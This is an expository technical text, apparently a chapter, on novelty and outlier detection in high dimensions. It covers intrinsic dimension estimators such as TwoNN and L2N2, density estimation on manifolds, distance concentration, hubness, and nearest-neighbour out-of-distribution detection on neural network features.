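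Lookout also handles each example's own bump inconsistently. It includes the bump in the scores used to fit its model of extreme scores, but leaves it out of the scores it then tests. This does little harm when many bumps overlap at each example, but it would make Lookout flag normal points when an example's own bump dominates its score.

In high dimensions, choosing a bandwidth is largely a choice between ranking points by their distance to the nearest example and ranking them by their distance to the mean, neither of which needs a bandwidth. Narrow kernels give the first ranking. Extremely wide kernels give the second, because they merge into one broad hump centred on the mean.

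A worse density estimate can give a better detector. In the earlier case of the shifted point and a million Gaussian examples in a thousand dimensions, the point's distance to its nearest example is almost five standard deviations above the average for normal points. Its squared distance from the mean is 5.6 standard deviations above average, so the wide bumps detect it slightly better, although their density estimate is far worse.

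The ranking reverses if the normal data form two equal clusters whose centres are √d apart and the new point comes from a third cluster halfway between them. The squared distance to the overall mean averages 1,250 for normal points and 1,000 for the new one, so wide bumps give the new point a higher density than almost any normal point. The nearest-example detector flags it almost every time. Maximising leave-one-out likelihood would give narrow bumps in both cases, because the likelihood depends only on the normal examples, not on where novelties will appear.

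## How many dimensions does real data have, and how much does that help?

Each point on a wire bent into a spiral has three coordinates, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate a point on it. The wire's ambient dimension D is three, and its intrinsic dimension d is one because near any point it runs in only one direction. A crumpled sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension two.

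More precisely, the intrinsic dimension at a data point describes how fast the probability inside a small ball around the point grows with the ball's radius r. Doubling r doubles that probability if the data lie along a wire, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in general. The intrinsic dimension is the exponent d in the limit as r shrinks to zero.

A manifold is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space up close, as the wire and the sheet do. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data such as images and text lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. Many researchers credit this with part of deep learning's success, but the hypothesis is still debated (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*).

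A finite set of examples can't determine the dimension of the data by itself. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through every point of any dataset, so the examples could always have come from a one-dimensional distribution. Only the distribution behind the examples has an intrinsic dimension. To estimate it, we have to assume that the manifold the distribution lies on does not bend much between neighbouring examples.

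### Estimating d from neighbour distances

Levina and Bickel proposed a maximum likelihood estimator in 2004, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls one of the most influential methods. Let T₁ to T_k be the distances from an example to its k nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant and the manifold roughly flat out to distance T_k, the k − 1 closer neighbours are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. Each of them lies within a fraction u of the radius with probability u^d, so the density of that fraction is d·u^(d−1). The log-likelihood of the observed fractions uᵢ = Tᵢ/T_k is, up to a constant,

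(k − 1) · log d + (d − 1) · [log u₁ + … + log u_(k−1)]

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d̂ = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))]

The estimated dimension is high when the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance. This happens in a high-dimensional ball because most of its volume is near the surface. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) derives essentially the same formula by multiplying the probabilities of successive neighbour distances.

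With k = 20, the estimate d̂ at a single example has a standard deviation of about a quarter of d, so it has to be averaged over many examples. Levina and Bickel averaged d̂ directly. MacKay and Ghahramani later argued for averaging 1/d̂ and inverting the result, which Binnie and colleagues describe as a significant improvement when k is small.

The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only k = 2. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. The single fraction u is then 1/μ, and since u is below 1/m with probability m^(−d), the distribution of μ is

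F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula doesn't include the density of the data, so the density only has to be roughly constant out to the second neighbour. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.035 in 20.

Rearranging the formula gives −log(1 − F) = d · log μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues fit this line to the observed ratios after dropping the largest tenth, because the largest ratios can distort the estimate. In their test on 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

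The maximum likelihood estimate of the dimension is easy to compute by hand, since it is the number of ratios divided by the sum of their logarithms. Suppose five examples have ratios of 1.05, 1.20, 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.182, 0.344, 0.604 and 1.151, which add up to 2.33, so the estimate is 5/2.33 = 2.15. The data probably lie on something like a two-dimensional sheet, although with only five ratios the estimate has an error of about 45%.

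### The L2N2 estimator

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, take the logarithm twice. Their L2N2 estimator, published in March 2026, averages −log(log μ) over the examples. For large samples the average approaches log d + 0.577, where 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Subtracting the constant and exponentiating gives d. (The printed formula adds the constant, which would make every estimate about three times too large.)

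For the same five ratios, the average is 1.231 and the estimate is e^0.654 = 1.92. The second logarithm makes large ratios matter less and ratios close to 1 matter more. If the last ratio were 10 instead of 3.16, the TwoNN estimate would fall to 1.44 and the L2N2 estimate only to 1.67. Changing the first ratio from 1.05 to 1.001 would hardly move the TwoNN estimate but would raise the L2N2 estimate to 4.2.

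Ong and colleagues prove that the limit is universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the data are distributed over the manifold or on the manifold's shape. The manifold must be smooth, and the density must have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough examples, the surroundings of each one look like points scattered at random, at a constant rate, through flat d-dimensional space.
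2. Examples whose neighbours are far away become too rare to affect the average.
3. For points scattered in flat space, log μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of −log(log μ) is then exactly log d + 0.577, whatever the rate.

Ong and colleagues note that the Levina–Bickel estimator is also universal, so universality doesn't distinguish L2N2 from older methods, but the methods differ in accuracy on finite samples. On 24 artificial manifolds of 1 to 70 dimensions, with 2,500 points each, L2N2's estimates of the dimension were off by 10.0% on average, TwoNN's by 11.0% and Levina–Bickel's by 16.0%.

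Most of that advantage probably comes from calibration rather than the second logarithm. Before using L2N2, Ong and colleagues run it on Gaussian samples of the same size with known dimensions, and correct its output to match those dimensions. When the formula F(μ) holds exactly, L2N2 has about 28% more random error than the maximum likelihood version of TwoNN, and TwoNN might do as well if it were calibrated the same way. The correction also depends on the range of dimensions used for calibration, 1 to 20 for the artificial manifolds and 10 to 40 for most real datasets, so the user needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand.

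### Why estimates come out too low

All these estimators assume that the density is constant out to a point's nearest neighbours, but in high dimensions the neighbours are too far away for this to hold. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, the distance from a typical point to its nearest neighbour is about the radius of the ball. The neighbourhood then extends past the edge of the data, where there are no points to count. Binnie and colleagues list this boundary effect and the shortage of samples as the usual explanations for why estimators underestimate the dimension.

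Gaussian data allow a rough prediction of the bias. The estimators measure how fast the number of examples grows with the radius, but they measure it at the distance of the nearest neighbours instead of at zero. The counting argument that gave Biroli and Mézard's lower border h_G also gives this growth rate. For n points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the estimate is about

d · (1 − s²), where log(1/s) − s(1 − s) = (2/d) · log n

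and s lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the result for two sample sizes, and the sample needed to come within 10% of the truth.

| True dimension | Estimate from 5,000 points | Estimate from 1,000,000 points | Points needed for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19 | about 12,000 |
| 50 | 35 | 40 | about 10^10 |
| 100 | 54 | 64 | about 2 × 10^20 |

The required sample size grows as e^(0.47d). Similarly, when Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, both TwoNN and Levina–Bickel underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. Adding ambient coordinates to data with 50 intrinsic dimensions made little difference.

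However, Binnie and colleagues found that dimension estimates were often too high for data sampled from SO(n), the set of rotations in n dimensions.

### Images and sound

The measured dimensions are far below the number of coordinates. The first two rows of the table are older results, included because many later papers compare against them.

| Data | Coordinates | Examples | Estimator | Estimate |
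|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of one sculpted face (Facco and colleagues) | 4,096 | over 400 | TwoNN | 3.5 |
| Handwritten 2s from MNIST (Facco and colleagues) | 784 | 300 to 500 | TwoNN | 13.4 |
| Recordings of spoken letters, Isolet (Ong and colleagues) | 617 | 7,797 | L2N2, TwoNN and a variant | 10 to 12 |

The faces are a useful check because only the pose and the direction of the light vary, which gives a true dimension of three.

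*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the most recent estimates for ordinary photographs. It applies TwoNN to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates and 6,000 images per class, and estimates 21 dimensions for cats and 23 for trucks. For larger images of scenes such as bedrooms, with 150,528 coordinates, the estimate is about 45. The paper treats these values as lower bounds because none of the samples is exponentially large in the dimension. By the Gaussian formula, an estimate near 20 from a few thousand points suggests a true value only slightly higher, but with an estimate near 45 the true value could be much higher.

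L2N2 gives higher estimates of intrinsic dimension than TwoNN on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs. To test which estimate was closer for the digits, Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress each image to a short code of numbers and then rebuild the image from it. The error was about a fifth higher when the code length matched the TwoNN estimate than when it matched the L2N2 estimate, and longer codes didn't reduce it further. This is only weak evidence for the higher estimate, because a continuous code can need more numbers than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but a continuous code needs two numbers to distinguish all its points.

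### Text and the layers of neural networks

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a list of numbers for each one in a table called the token embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of each token in four open models. On a manifold, the logarithm of this count rises linearly with the logarithm of r, and the slope is the dimension. This holds up to a distance called the reach, beyond which the manifold may bend back on itself. If the slope changes significantly within the reach, their test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

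| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Median slope, small radius | Median slope, larger radius | Tokens where the test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 50,257 | 389 | 14 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32,016 | 48 | 6 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 50,254 | 108 | 5 | 54 |

The test rejects the hypothesis at no more than about one token in 600. One rejection is enough to refute the claim that all the tokens lie on a single smooth manifold with the assumed reach, but most tokens may still have regular surroundings. Failing to reject the hypothesis at a token isn't evidence that its surroundings are regular, though. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and acknowledge that a manifold with sharper bends could still fit.

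The spread of the slopes is a bigger problem for a novelty detector. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a small-radius slope below 20 and another quarter have one above 531, so no single d describes the whole table. High slopes are hard to interpret as dimensions. At a slope of 389, increasing the radius by less than 3% would raise the number of tokens within it from one to the entire vocabulary, which is another case of distance concentration. For Llemma, the quartiles all equal the number of coordinates, which looks more like a ceiling in the method than a measurement.

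These are embeddings of single tokens, whereas a detector for text would usually score whole passages. Schulte and Rügamer came closer to that by running 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three language models and recording each layer's activations at the last token. They also ran 500 images from each of seven categories through several image classifiers. In nearly every network, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell later.

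That rise can't be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension. The layers of these networks are Lipschitz, at least for inputs of limited size, so each one stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. A layer therefore maps a ball of radius r into a ball of radius L·r, which holds at least as much probability as the original ball did. L stops mattering as r goes to zero, so the exponent d cannot increase. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They suggest reading the estimates as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, because an entropy computed from that spread rose and fell in almost the same way.

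Their theorem is about the limit of zero radius, but a detector always works at a nonzero radius. Suppose the data vary a lot in two directions and very slightly in twenty others. The true dimension is 22, but with a few thousand examples the data look two-dimensional. If a layer magnifies the slight variations until they are as large as the gaps between examples, the estimated dimension rises although the true dimension has not changed. The higher estimate also applies to a detector built on that layer.

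The strict definition of intrinsic dimension matters little in practice, and text is the clearest example. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many possible passages, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that the representations of these passages have intrinsic dimension zero at every layer. This doesn't make density estimation on text any easier.

### Faster rates on a manifold

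An ordinary kernel density estimate divides by h^D. Data on a d-dimensional manifold fill only a d-dimensional slice of each kernel, so estimating the density along the manifold requires dividing by h^d instead.

Ozakin and Gray showed in 2009 that the estimate with this change converges even when nobody knows the manifold, only its dimension. With h proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), its squared error shrinks as

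n^(−4/(d+4))

which is the ordinary rate with d in place of D. The bias stays of order h², since a smooth manifold departs from its tangent plane only by about h² within distance h, and the variance now depends on h^d instead of h^D.

*Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (Kendrick, 2025) extends the result to sets that are not manifolds but have d-dimensional tangent planes almost everywhere. These include sets of sparse vectors, in which most coordinates are zero, and sets of low-rank matrices. For vectors with a thousand coordinates, at most three of them nonzero, d is 3, and cutting the squared error tenfold takes 56 times as many examples.

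In a detector with a single bandwidth h, replacing h^D by h^d multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of points stays the same and only the choice of h matters. For 6,000 images, Scott's factor is 0.997 with D = 3,072 and 0.70 with d = 20. Leave-one-out likelihood can adapt h to the intrinsic dimension without an estimate of d.

Nearest-neighbour distances also depend on the intrinsic dimension d, shrinking as n^(−1/d) as the number of examples n grows. Halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes 2^d times as many examples, a factor of about a million for d = 20 and about 10^925 for d = 3,072.

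Low intrinsic dimension greatly reduces the number of examples needed for the CIFAR-10 photographs, but that number is still very large. Cutting the squared error tenfold takes 10^769 times as many examples if the data fill all 3,072 dimensions, 2 × 10^12 times as many if d = 45, and a million times as many if d = 20. The exact calculation for a 20-dimensional Gaussian gave about 2 × 10^13 examples for a typical error of 32% at the centre, and each CIFAR-10 class has 6,000. A dataset like the sculpted faces, with d = 3, needs few enough examples that collecting them is easy.

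### Noise and pieces of different dimension

Real measurements contain noise, which moves points off the manifold in every direction, so strictly the intrinsic dimension equals D. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave 2 on random subsets of about 1,000 points, but the estimate climbed as they used more points. Neighbours are closer together in a larger sample, so noise makes up more of the distance between them. If the plane is a unit square and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0002, noise separates two points by about 0.0013. Neighbours on the plane are about 0.016 apart with 1,000 points and 0.0022 apart with 50,000.

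The fast rate on a manifold therefore holds only while the bandwidth is wider than the noise. Facco and colleagues recommend estimating d for a range of sample sizes and looking for a plateau. They took their estimate of 13.4 for handwritten 2s from such a plateau because the full set of 1,032 images gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

No estimator handles noise well. Ong and colleagues placed 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate, which raised the L2N2 estimate from 6.1 to 8.5. They list a TwoNN estimate of 10.2 at the same noise level. At a tenth of that level, they list 8.6 for TwoNN and 6.2 for L2N2. But the TwoNN figures come from tests by Binnie and colleagues, and the noise was probably not comparable, since the two methods use the same ratios.

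Data can also consist of separate pieces. Schulte and Rügamer cite a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues, who found evidence that image datasets are unions of disconnected manifolds, with estimated dimensions that differ between classes. The fast rate still holds on each piece, but a single threshold gives different false-alarm rates on pieces of different dimension. Suppose 5,000 examples lie on a line of length 1 and another 5,000 on a separate unit square. Within 0.01 of a new point there are on average 100 examples on the line but only 1.6 on the square. A detector that requires at least one example within that distance would flag about 21% of normal points on the square and practically none on the line. Its overall false-alarm rate of about 10% would hide this difference. If the pieces were two classes of images, nearly all the false alarms would come from the higher-dimensional class.

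### Novelties that leave the manifold

Low intrinsic dimension can also make novelties stand out. Suppose a thousand examples are scattered along a wire 10 units long. A new point on the wire is on average 0.005 from its nearest example, so a point 0.1 off the wire is at least 20 times that distance from its nearest example. The same applies to the ten sensors that should always agree.

The advantage shrinks as d rises, because the examples are farther apart and a small move off the surface barely changes the distance to the nearest one. With 5,000 examples from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian on a flat surface in 3,072-dimensional space, a normal point is typically about 3.4 from its nearest example, and 5% of normal points are more than about 4.1 away. Moving a point a distance δ off the surface changes its nearest distance from r to √(r² + δ²). If the detector flags points beyond 4.1,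 a typical point has to move about 2.4 off the surface to have an even chance of being flagged, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the data in any direction. With a million examples, it would still have to move about 1.8.

Whether 2.4 units is a lot depends on how the change is spread across coordinates. A shift of 0.05 in each of the 3,052 unused coordinates adds up to 2.8 units, so the detector would usually catch it, although it would be hard to see in any one coordinate. A shift of 2 units in a single unused coordinate would usually go undetected, even though normal examples never vary in that coordinate.

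Some novelties lie on the manifold, such as the reading of 5.5 in the gap between a machine's idle and busy modes, or a familiar face in an unfamiliar combination of pose and lighting. Distance from the manifold can't reveal these, so the detector can find them only if the examples are dense enough to show the gaps they fall in, which is seldom true in 20 dimensions.

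## Do distance-based outlier scores still work in many dimensions?

Distance-based scores still work in many dimensions when a novel point differs from the normal examples in enough of those dimensions. When it differs in only a few, the ordinary variation in the others hides the difference.

### Sums, ratios and angles

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th nearest example, so it ignores how close the nearer ones are. Suppose k = 3 and the three nearest examples are at distances 1, 1 and 4 from one new point, and 4, 4 and 4 from another. Both points score 4, although the first has two examples close by. Angiulli and Pizzuti, in *Outlier Mining in Large High-Dimensional Data Sets*, add up the k distances instead, which gives scores of 6 and 12.

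Both scores do badly when some normal data are denser than others. Suppose a machine's normal readings are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in one mode and 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the other. A new reading of 2.3 lies beyond the first group by ten times the gap between its neighbouring readings, while 18 lies beyond the second group by just one such gap. With k = 2, the k-nearest-neighbour distance is 1.1 for the reading of 2.3 and 4 for the reading of 18. The normal readings 10 and 16 also score 4, so any threshold that accepts them accepts 2.3 as well.

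The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a conference tutorial, build it in three steps:

1. The reachability distance from a point p to an example o is reach(p, o) = max{k-distance of o, distance from p to o}. The maximum stops the density from exploding when p almost coincides with an example.
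2. The local density at p is lrd(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k nearest examples o).
3. The score is LOF(p) = (average of lrd(o) over those k examples) / lrd(p).

A local outlier factor near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. With k = 2, all eight normal readings score exactly 1. For the reading of 2.3, the reachability distances average 1.05, against 0.15 for its two neighbours, so it scores 1.05/0.15 = 7. For the reading of 18, the averages are 4 and 3, so it scores 4/3 = 1.33. The local outlier factor ranks 2.3 as far more novel than 18, while plain distance ranks 18 as more novel.

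The angle-based score is the variance of the angles that pairs of examples form at a point, with less weight on distant pairs. A low variance marks the point as novel, because from a point well outside the data all the examples lie in roughly the same direction, while from a point inside they lie on all sides. Distance concentration affects angles too, because three points at nearly equal distances from one another form a nearly equilateral triangle. In high dimensions, almost every angle is therefore close to 60 degrees.

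### One large shift or many small ones

The squared distance between two standard Gaussian points in d dimensions has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Shifting one of the points to make it novel adds the squared length of the shift to the mean. A shift of 6 standard deviations in one coordinate therefore adds 36, and a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate adds 0.25d. The table gives both increases in units of √(8d).

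| Dimension d | √(8d) | Shift of 6 in one coordinate | Shift of 0.5 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 28 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 283 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

The two shifts are equally visible at 144 dimensions, and above that the many small shifts are easier to detect, as in the earlier example with a million Gaussian points. A shift of δ in each of m coordinates adds mδ² to the expected squared distance, so m has to grow at least as fast as √d for the shift to stay detectable from distances. The theorem of Vandaele and colleagues has the same √d threshold.

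A detector can do better than the table suggests. Only 2d of the variance 8d comes from the new point's own distance from the centre. The other 6d comes from the example it is compared with, and mostly cancels when a detector compares every new point with the same large set of examples. The score's standard deviation is then about √(2d), half of √(8d), so each shift counts for up to twice as many standard deviations. In a thousand dimensions, the shift in every coordinate counts for 5.6 standard deviations, but the single large shift still counts for only 0.8.

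### Planted outliers

Zimek and colleagues tested two such scores, the k-nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, using neighbourhoods of 50 points. Their data were 100,000 points in up to 1,000 dimensions, drawn from either a uniform cube or a standard Gaussian. With no outlier in the data, the normalised distances converged on a single value and the local outlier factors on 1 as the dimension rose. They then planted one outlier at 0.9 in every coordinate of the cube, or at two standard deviations in every coordinate of the Gaussian. Its local outlier factor became more extreme relative to those of the other points as the dimension rose.

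Schubert (2013), in *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, repeated the tests with 10,000 points. In a thousand dimensions, the largest distance between two ordinary points was well below the smallest distance from any of them to the outlier. For the Gaussian data, a simple calculation puts ordinary points about 44.7 apart and the outlier about 70.7 from each of them, with a spread of about 1 in both cases. Schubert acknowledges that the two planted outliers are not comparable. A tenth of uniform values exceed the uniform outlier's value of 0.9, which corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations in a Gaussian. The Gaussian outlier was more extreme than that, so it stood out with fewer dimensions.

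These scores detect an outlier most easily when it deviates in every coordinate. In a second test, Zimek and colleagues kept 100 dimensions but gave the outlier an unusual value in only some of them, drawing its other coordinates from the same distribution as the ordinary points. For the Gaussian data, we can estimate how many unusual coordinates the outlier needs. Each one adds 3 to its expected squared distance from the centre, which for ordinary points averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. The outlier reaches a 5% false-alarm threshold with about 8 unusual coordinates, and it needs about 24 to lie farther out than all 100,000 ordinary points.

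Zimek and colleagues conclude that distance concentration is not itself the main problem, and Schubert describes the difficulty in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio. Some detectors therefore look for outliers in subsets of the features, but different outliers may stand out in different subsets.

### Hubs and antihubs

Neighbour counts also become lopsided in high dimensions. Let N_k(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average over a dataset is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours. In low dimensions, most points have a count near that average. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many neighbour lists, while most points appear in almost none. The points with the lowest counts are called antihubs.

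In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) took 10,000 random points and computed the skewness of N₅, the number of times a point appears among the five nearest neighbours of other points. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows with a long right-hand tail. For Gaussian points it rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. For uniform points it was 5.4 in 100 dimensions.

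Hubs arise because some points lie closer to the centre of the data than others, and so are closer on average to the other points. Radovanović and colleagues prove that this effect grows with dimension for Gaussian data. They take two points that are closer to the centre than is typical, each by a different fixed number of standard deviations, and show that the gap between their average distances to the rest of the data widens as dimensions are added.

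The size of the effect follows from a formula in Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, which holds in the limit of many dimensions. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds the average. For Gaussian data, the expected number of lists that contain the point is

N_k ≈ n · Φ( (√6 · Φ⁻¹(k/n) − √2 · z) / 2 )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With n = 10,000 and k = 5, a point three standard deviations closer to the centre than average appears in about 280 lists, and one two standard deviations closer in about 45. A point at the average distance appears in only 0.28. The typical point is thus an antihub, although nothing about it is unusual.

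This matters most for detectors that use N_k, the number of times a point appears in other points' k-nearest-neighbour lists, as the score and treat rarely listed points as outliers. Most ordinary points then tie at zero with the real outliers. Angiulli found that in ten dimensions, about a fifth of uniformly distributed points already had scores near the outlying end of the scale. AntiHub² reduces ties by combining each point's count with those of its neighbours.

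The k-nearest-neighbour distance suffers less in many dimensions, but it ends up ranking points by their distance from the centre. For independent coordinates with variance 1, it approaches √(|x|² + d) as the dimension d grows, where |x| is the distance from the centre. Hubs lie near the centre, so they get the lowest novelty scores. Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubs are themselves improbable points. The detector therefore misses improbable points near the centre, as would one that used the exact density.

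The effect is weaker in real data. Across 50 datasets, including medical, biological and text data, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each column, which keeps every coordinate's distribution but destroys the relations between coordinates. For Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters with 617 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14, shuffling raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5. In clustered data the hubs sit near the centres of the separate clusters, so the distance ranks points by how far they lie from the nearest cluster's centre.

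Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, found two kinds of hubs in five open language models. When a model ranks possible next tokens, the hubs are common words and punctuation marks, and they are useful guesses. On one text collection, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. When a researcher compares the model's internal representations by Euclidean distance, as a novelty detector would, the hubs are a nuisance. Nielsen and colleagues advise against such comparisons without a correction for hubs.

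### A score that does not concentrate

Angiulli's concentration-free outlier factor, or CFOF, turns the question of hubs around. It fixes a share ρ of the data, say 1%, and lengthens everyone's neighbour lists until that share of the points has x on its list:

CFOF(x) = the smallest k′/n for which N_k′(x) ≥ ρn

For Gaussian data in the limit of many dimensions, Angiulli's formula becomes

CFOF(x) ≈ Φ( (√2 · z + 2 · Φ⁻¹(ρ)) / √6 )

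With ρ = 1%, a point at the average distance from the centre scores 0.03, a point at the 5% threshold (z = 1.645) scores 0.17, and a point with z = 3 scores 0.43. The formula doesn't include the dimension, so these gaps are the same in any number of dimensions. By comparison, in 10,000 dimensions the k-nearest-neighbour distance is about 142.9 for the point with z = 3 and 141.4 for the point at the average distance.

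Angiulli defines a score as concentrating if, as the dimension grows, almost all points' scores end up within any given percentage of one reference score. CFOF does not concentrate for any fixed ρ between 0 and 1, Angiulli proves, if the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, with a kurtosis above 1. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a coordinate after rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform distribution, and 1 only for a variable that takes two values with equal probability. In that case, every point is equally far from the centre. Angiulli extends the result to independent coordinates with different distributions if their moments stay within common bounds, and asserts that it carries over to real data with many degrees of freedom. Under the same assumptions, Angiulli proves that the k-nearest-neighbour distance, the summed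 distance and the local outlier factor all concentrate.

The theorem describes only how widely the scores of ordinary points spread and does not include novel points. Angiulli also proves that the highest CFOF scores go to the points farthest from the centre, and the proof for the k-nearest-neighbour distance gives the same ranking. A detector that flags the top 5% would therefore flag the same points with either score. Avoiding concentration makes the scores easier to read and compare, but in this setting it does not catch more novelties.

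Some outlier scores still rank points well after they concentrate, but others do not. Angiulli simulated 1,000 points in up to 10,000 dimensions, and the standard deviation of every score except CFOF shrank relative to its mean. For the isolation forest, which cuts the data at random along one coordinate at a time and scores points by how quickly the cuts isolate them, the ratio of standard deviation to mean fell from 0.103 in one dimension to 0.018 in 10,000. By then its scores were almost unrelated to the distance from the centre. The cuts that isolate a point use only a handful of the 10,000 coordinates, so the score leaves out most of the differences that a distance adds up over all of them.

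CFOF does have an advantage on clustered data because it depends only on the order of the neighbours. Enlarging or moving a whole cluster therefore does not change the scores. In a test with two Gaussian clusters of 250 points, one a half-size copy of the other, it picked out the same points in both. With a single threshold on plain distance, most false alarms would fall in the larger, sparser cluster. The advantage requires that the clusters do not overlap and that ρ does not exceed the share of the data in the smallest one. Even then, clusters with a higher kurtosis contain more than their share of the outliers.

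### Nearest neighbours in neural features

Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how different two images are, so most recent detectors for images measure distance between the features that a neural network computes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did this with the k-nearest-neighbour distance, which researchers had largely neglected. They ran every training image through a trained classifier, recorded the features from the last layer before the output, and rescaled each feature vector to length 1. The novelty score of a new image is the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector.

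The table compares it with a method that fits a Gaussian to each class and uses the Mahalanobis distance. Each entry is the share of novel images that a detector misses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over several collections of such images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. Contrastive training pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes.

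| Normal images | Training of the network | k-nearest-neighbour distance | Gaussian per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 29% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 11% | 17% |
| ImageNet | standard | 55% | 87% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | 38% | 63% |

On the same contrastive CIFAR-10 features, the local outlier factor missed 40% of outliers, nearly four times as many as the plain distance to the kth nearest neighbour. Angiulli and Pizzuti's refinement, which averages the distances to all k neighbours instead of using only the kth, made little difference on ImageNet.

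The features matter more than the choice among these distances. Rescaling the feature vectors to length 1 lowered the share of missed novelties on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Normal images tend to produce longer vectors than novel ones, and long vectors lie farther apart, so without rescaling, normal images can look novel. Contrastive training helped on both collections because it gathers each class into a tight cluster, which keeps distances from concentrating even in the 2,048-dimensional ImageNet features.

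Sun and colleagues also found that a random 1% of the training images works almost as well as all of them. On ImageNet with contrastive features, the share of missed novelties rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. They reduced k from 1,000 to 10 at the same time, so in both cases the ball around a new image must hold about 0.1% of the reference images, and both scores estimate the same radius. The result therefore doesn't show an escape from the curse of dimensionality. The smaller sample only adds a little noise. A count of 10 fluctuates by about a third, but if the features have 20 intrinsic dimensions, that changes the radius by less than 2%.

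The boundary also gets coarser as k grows. ImageNet has about 1,000 images per class, so with k = 1,000 the ball has to hold as many images as a whole class. The score is then roughly the distance from a new image to the nearest class, and ten images are enough to locate a class. Following the outline of each class more closely would take a k much smaller than the class size, and then the number of examples would matter again.

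A coarse boundary should miss novelties that lie close to the normal classes, and later work found this weakness. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the k-nearest-neighbour distance on photographs of plants and animals outside ImageNet's categories, which resemble its images, and on close-ups of textures, which do not. It did well on the textures and much worse on the wildlife. They partly attributed this to training images with extreme feature values, which can lie closer to the novel images than to other normal ones. Limiting each coordinate of the stored features to a fixed range around its mean cut the share of wildlife images missed by 5.65 percentage points without worsening results on the textures.

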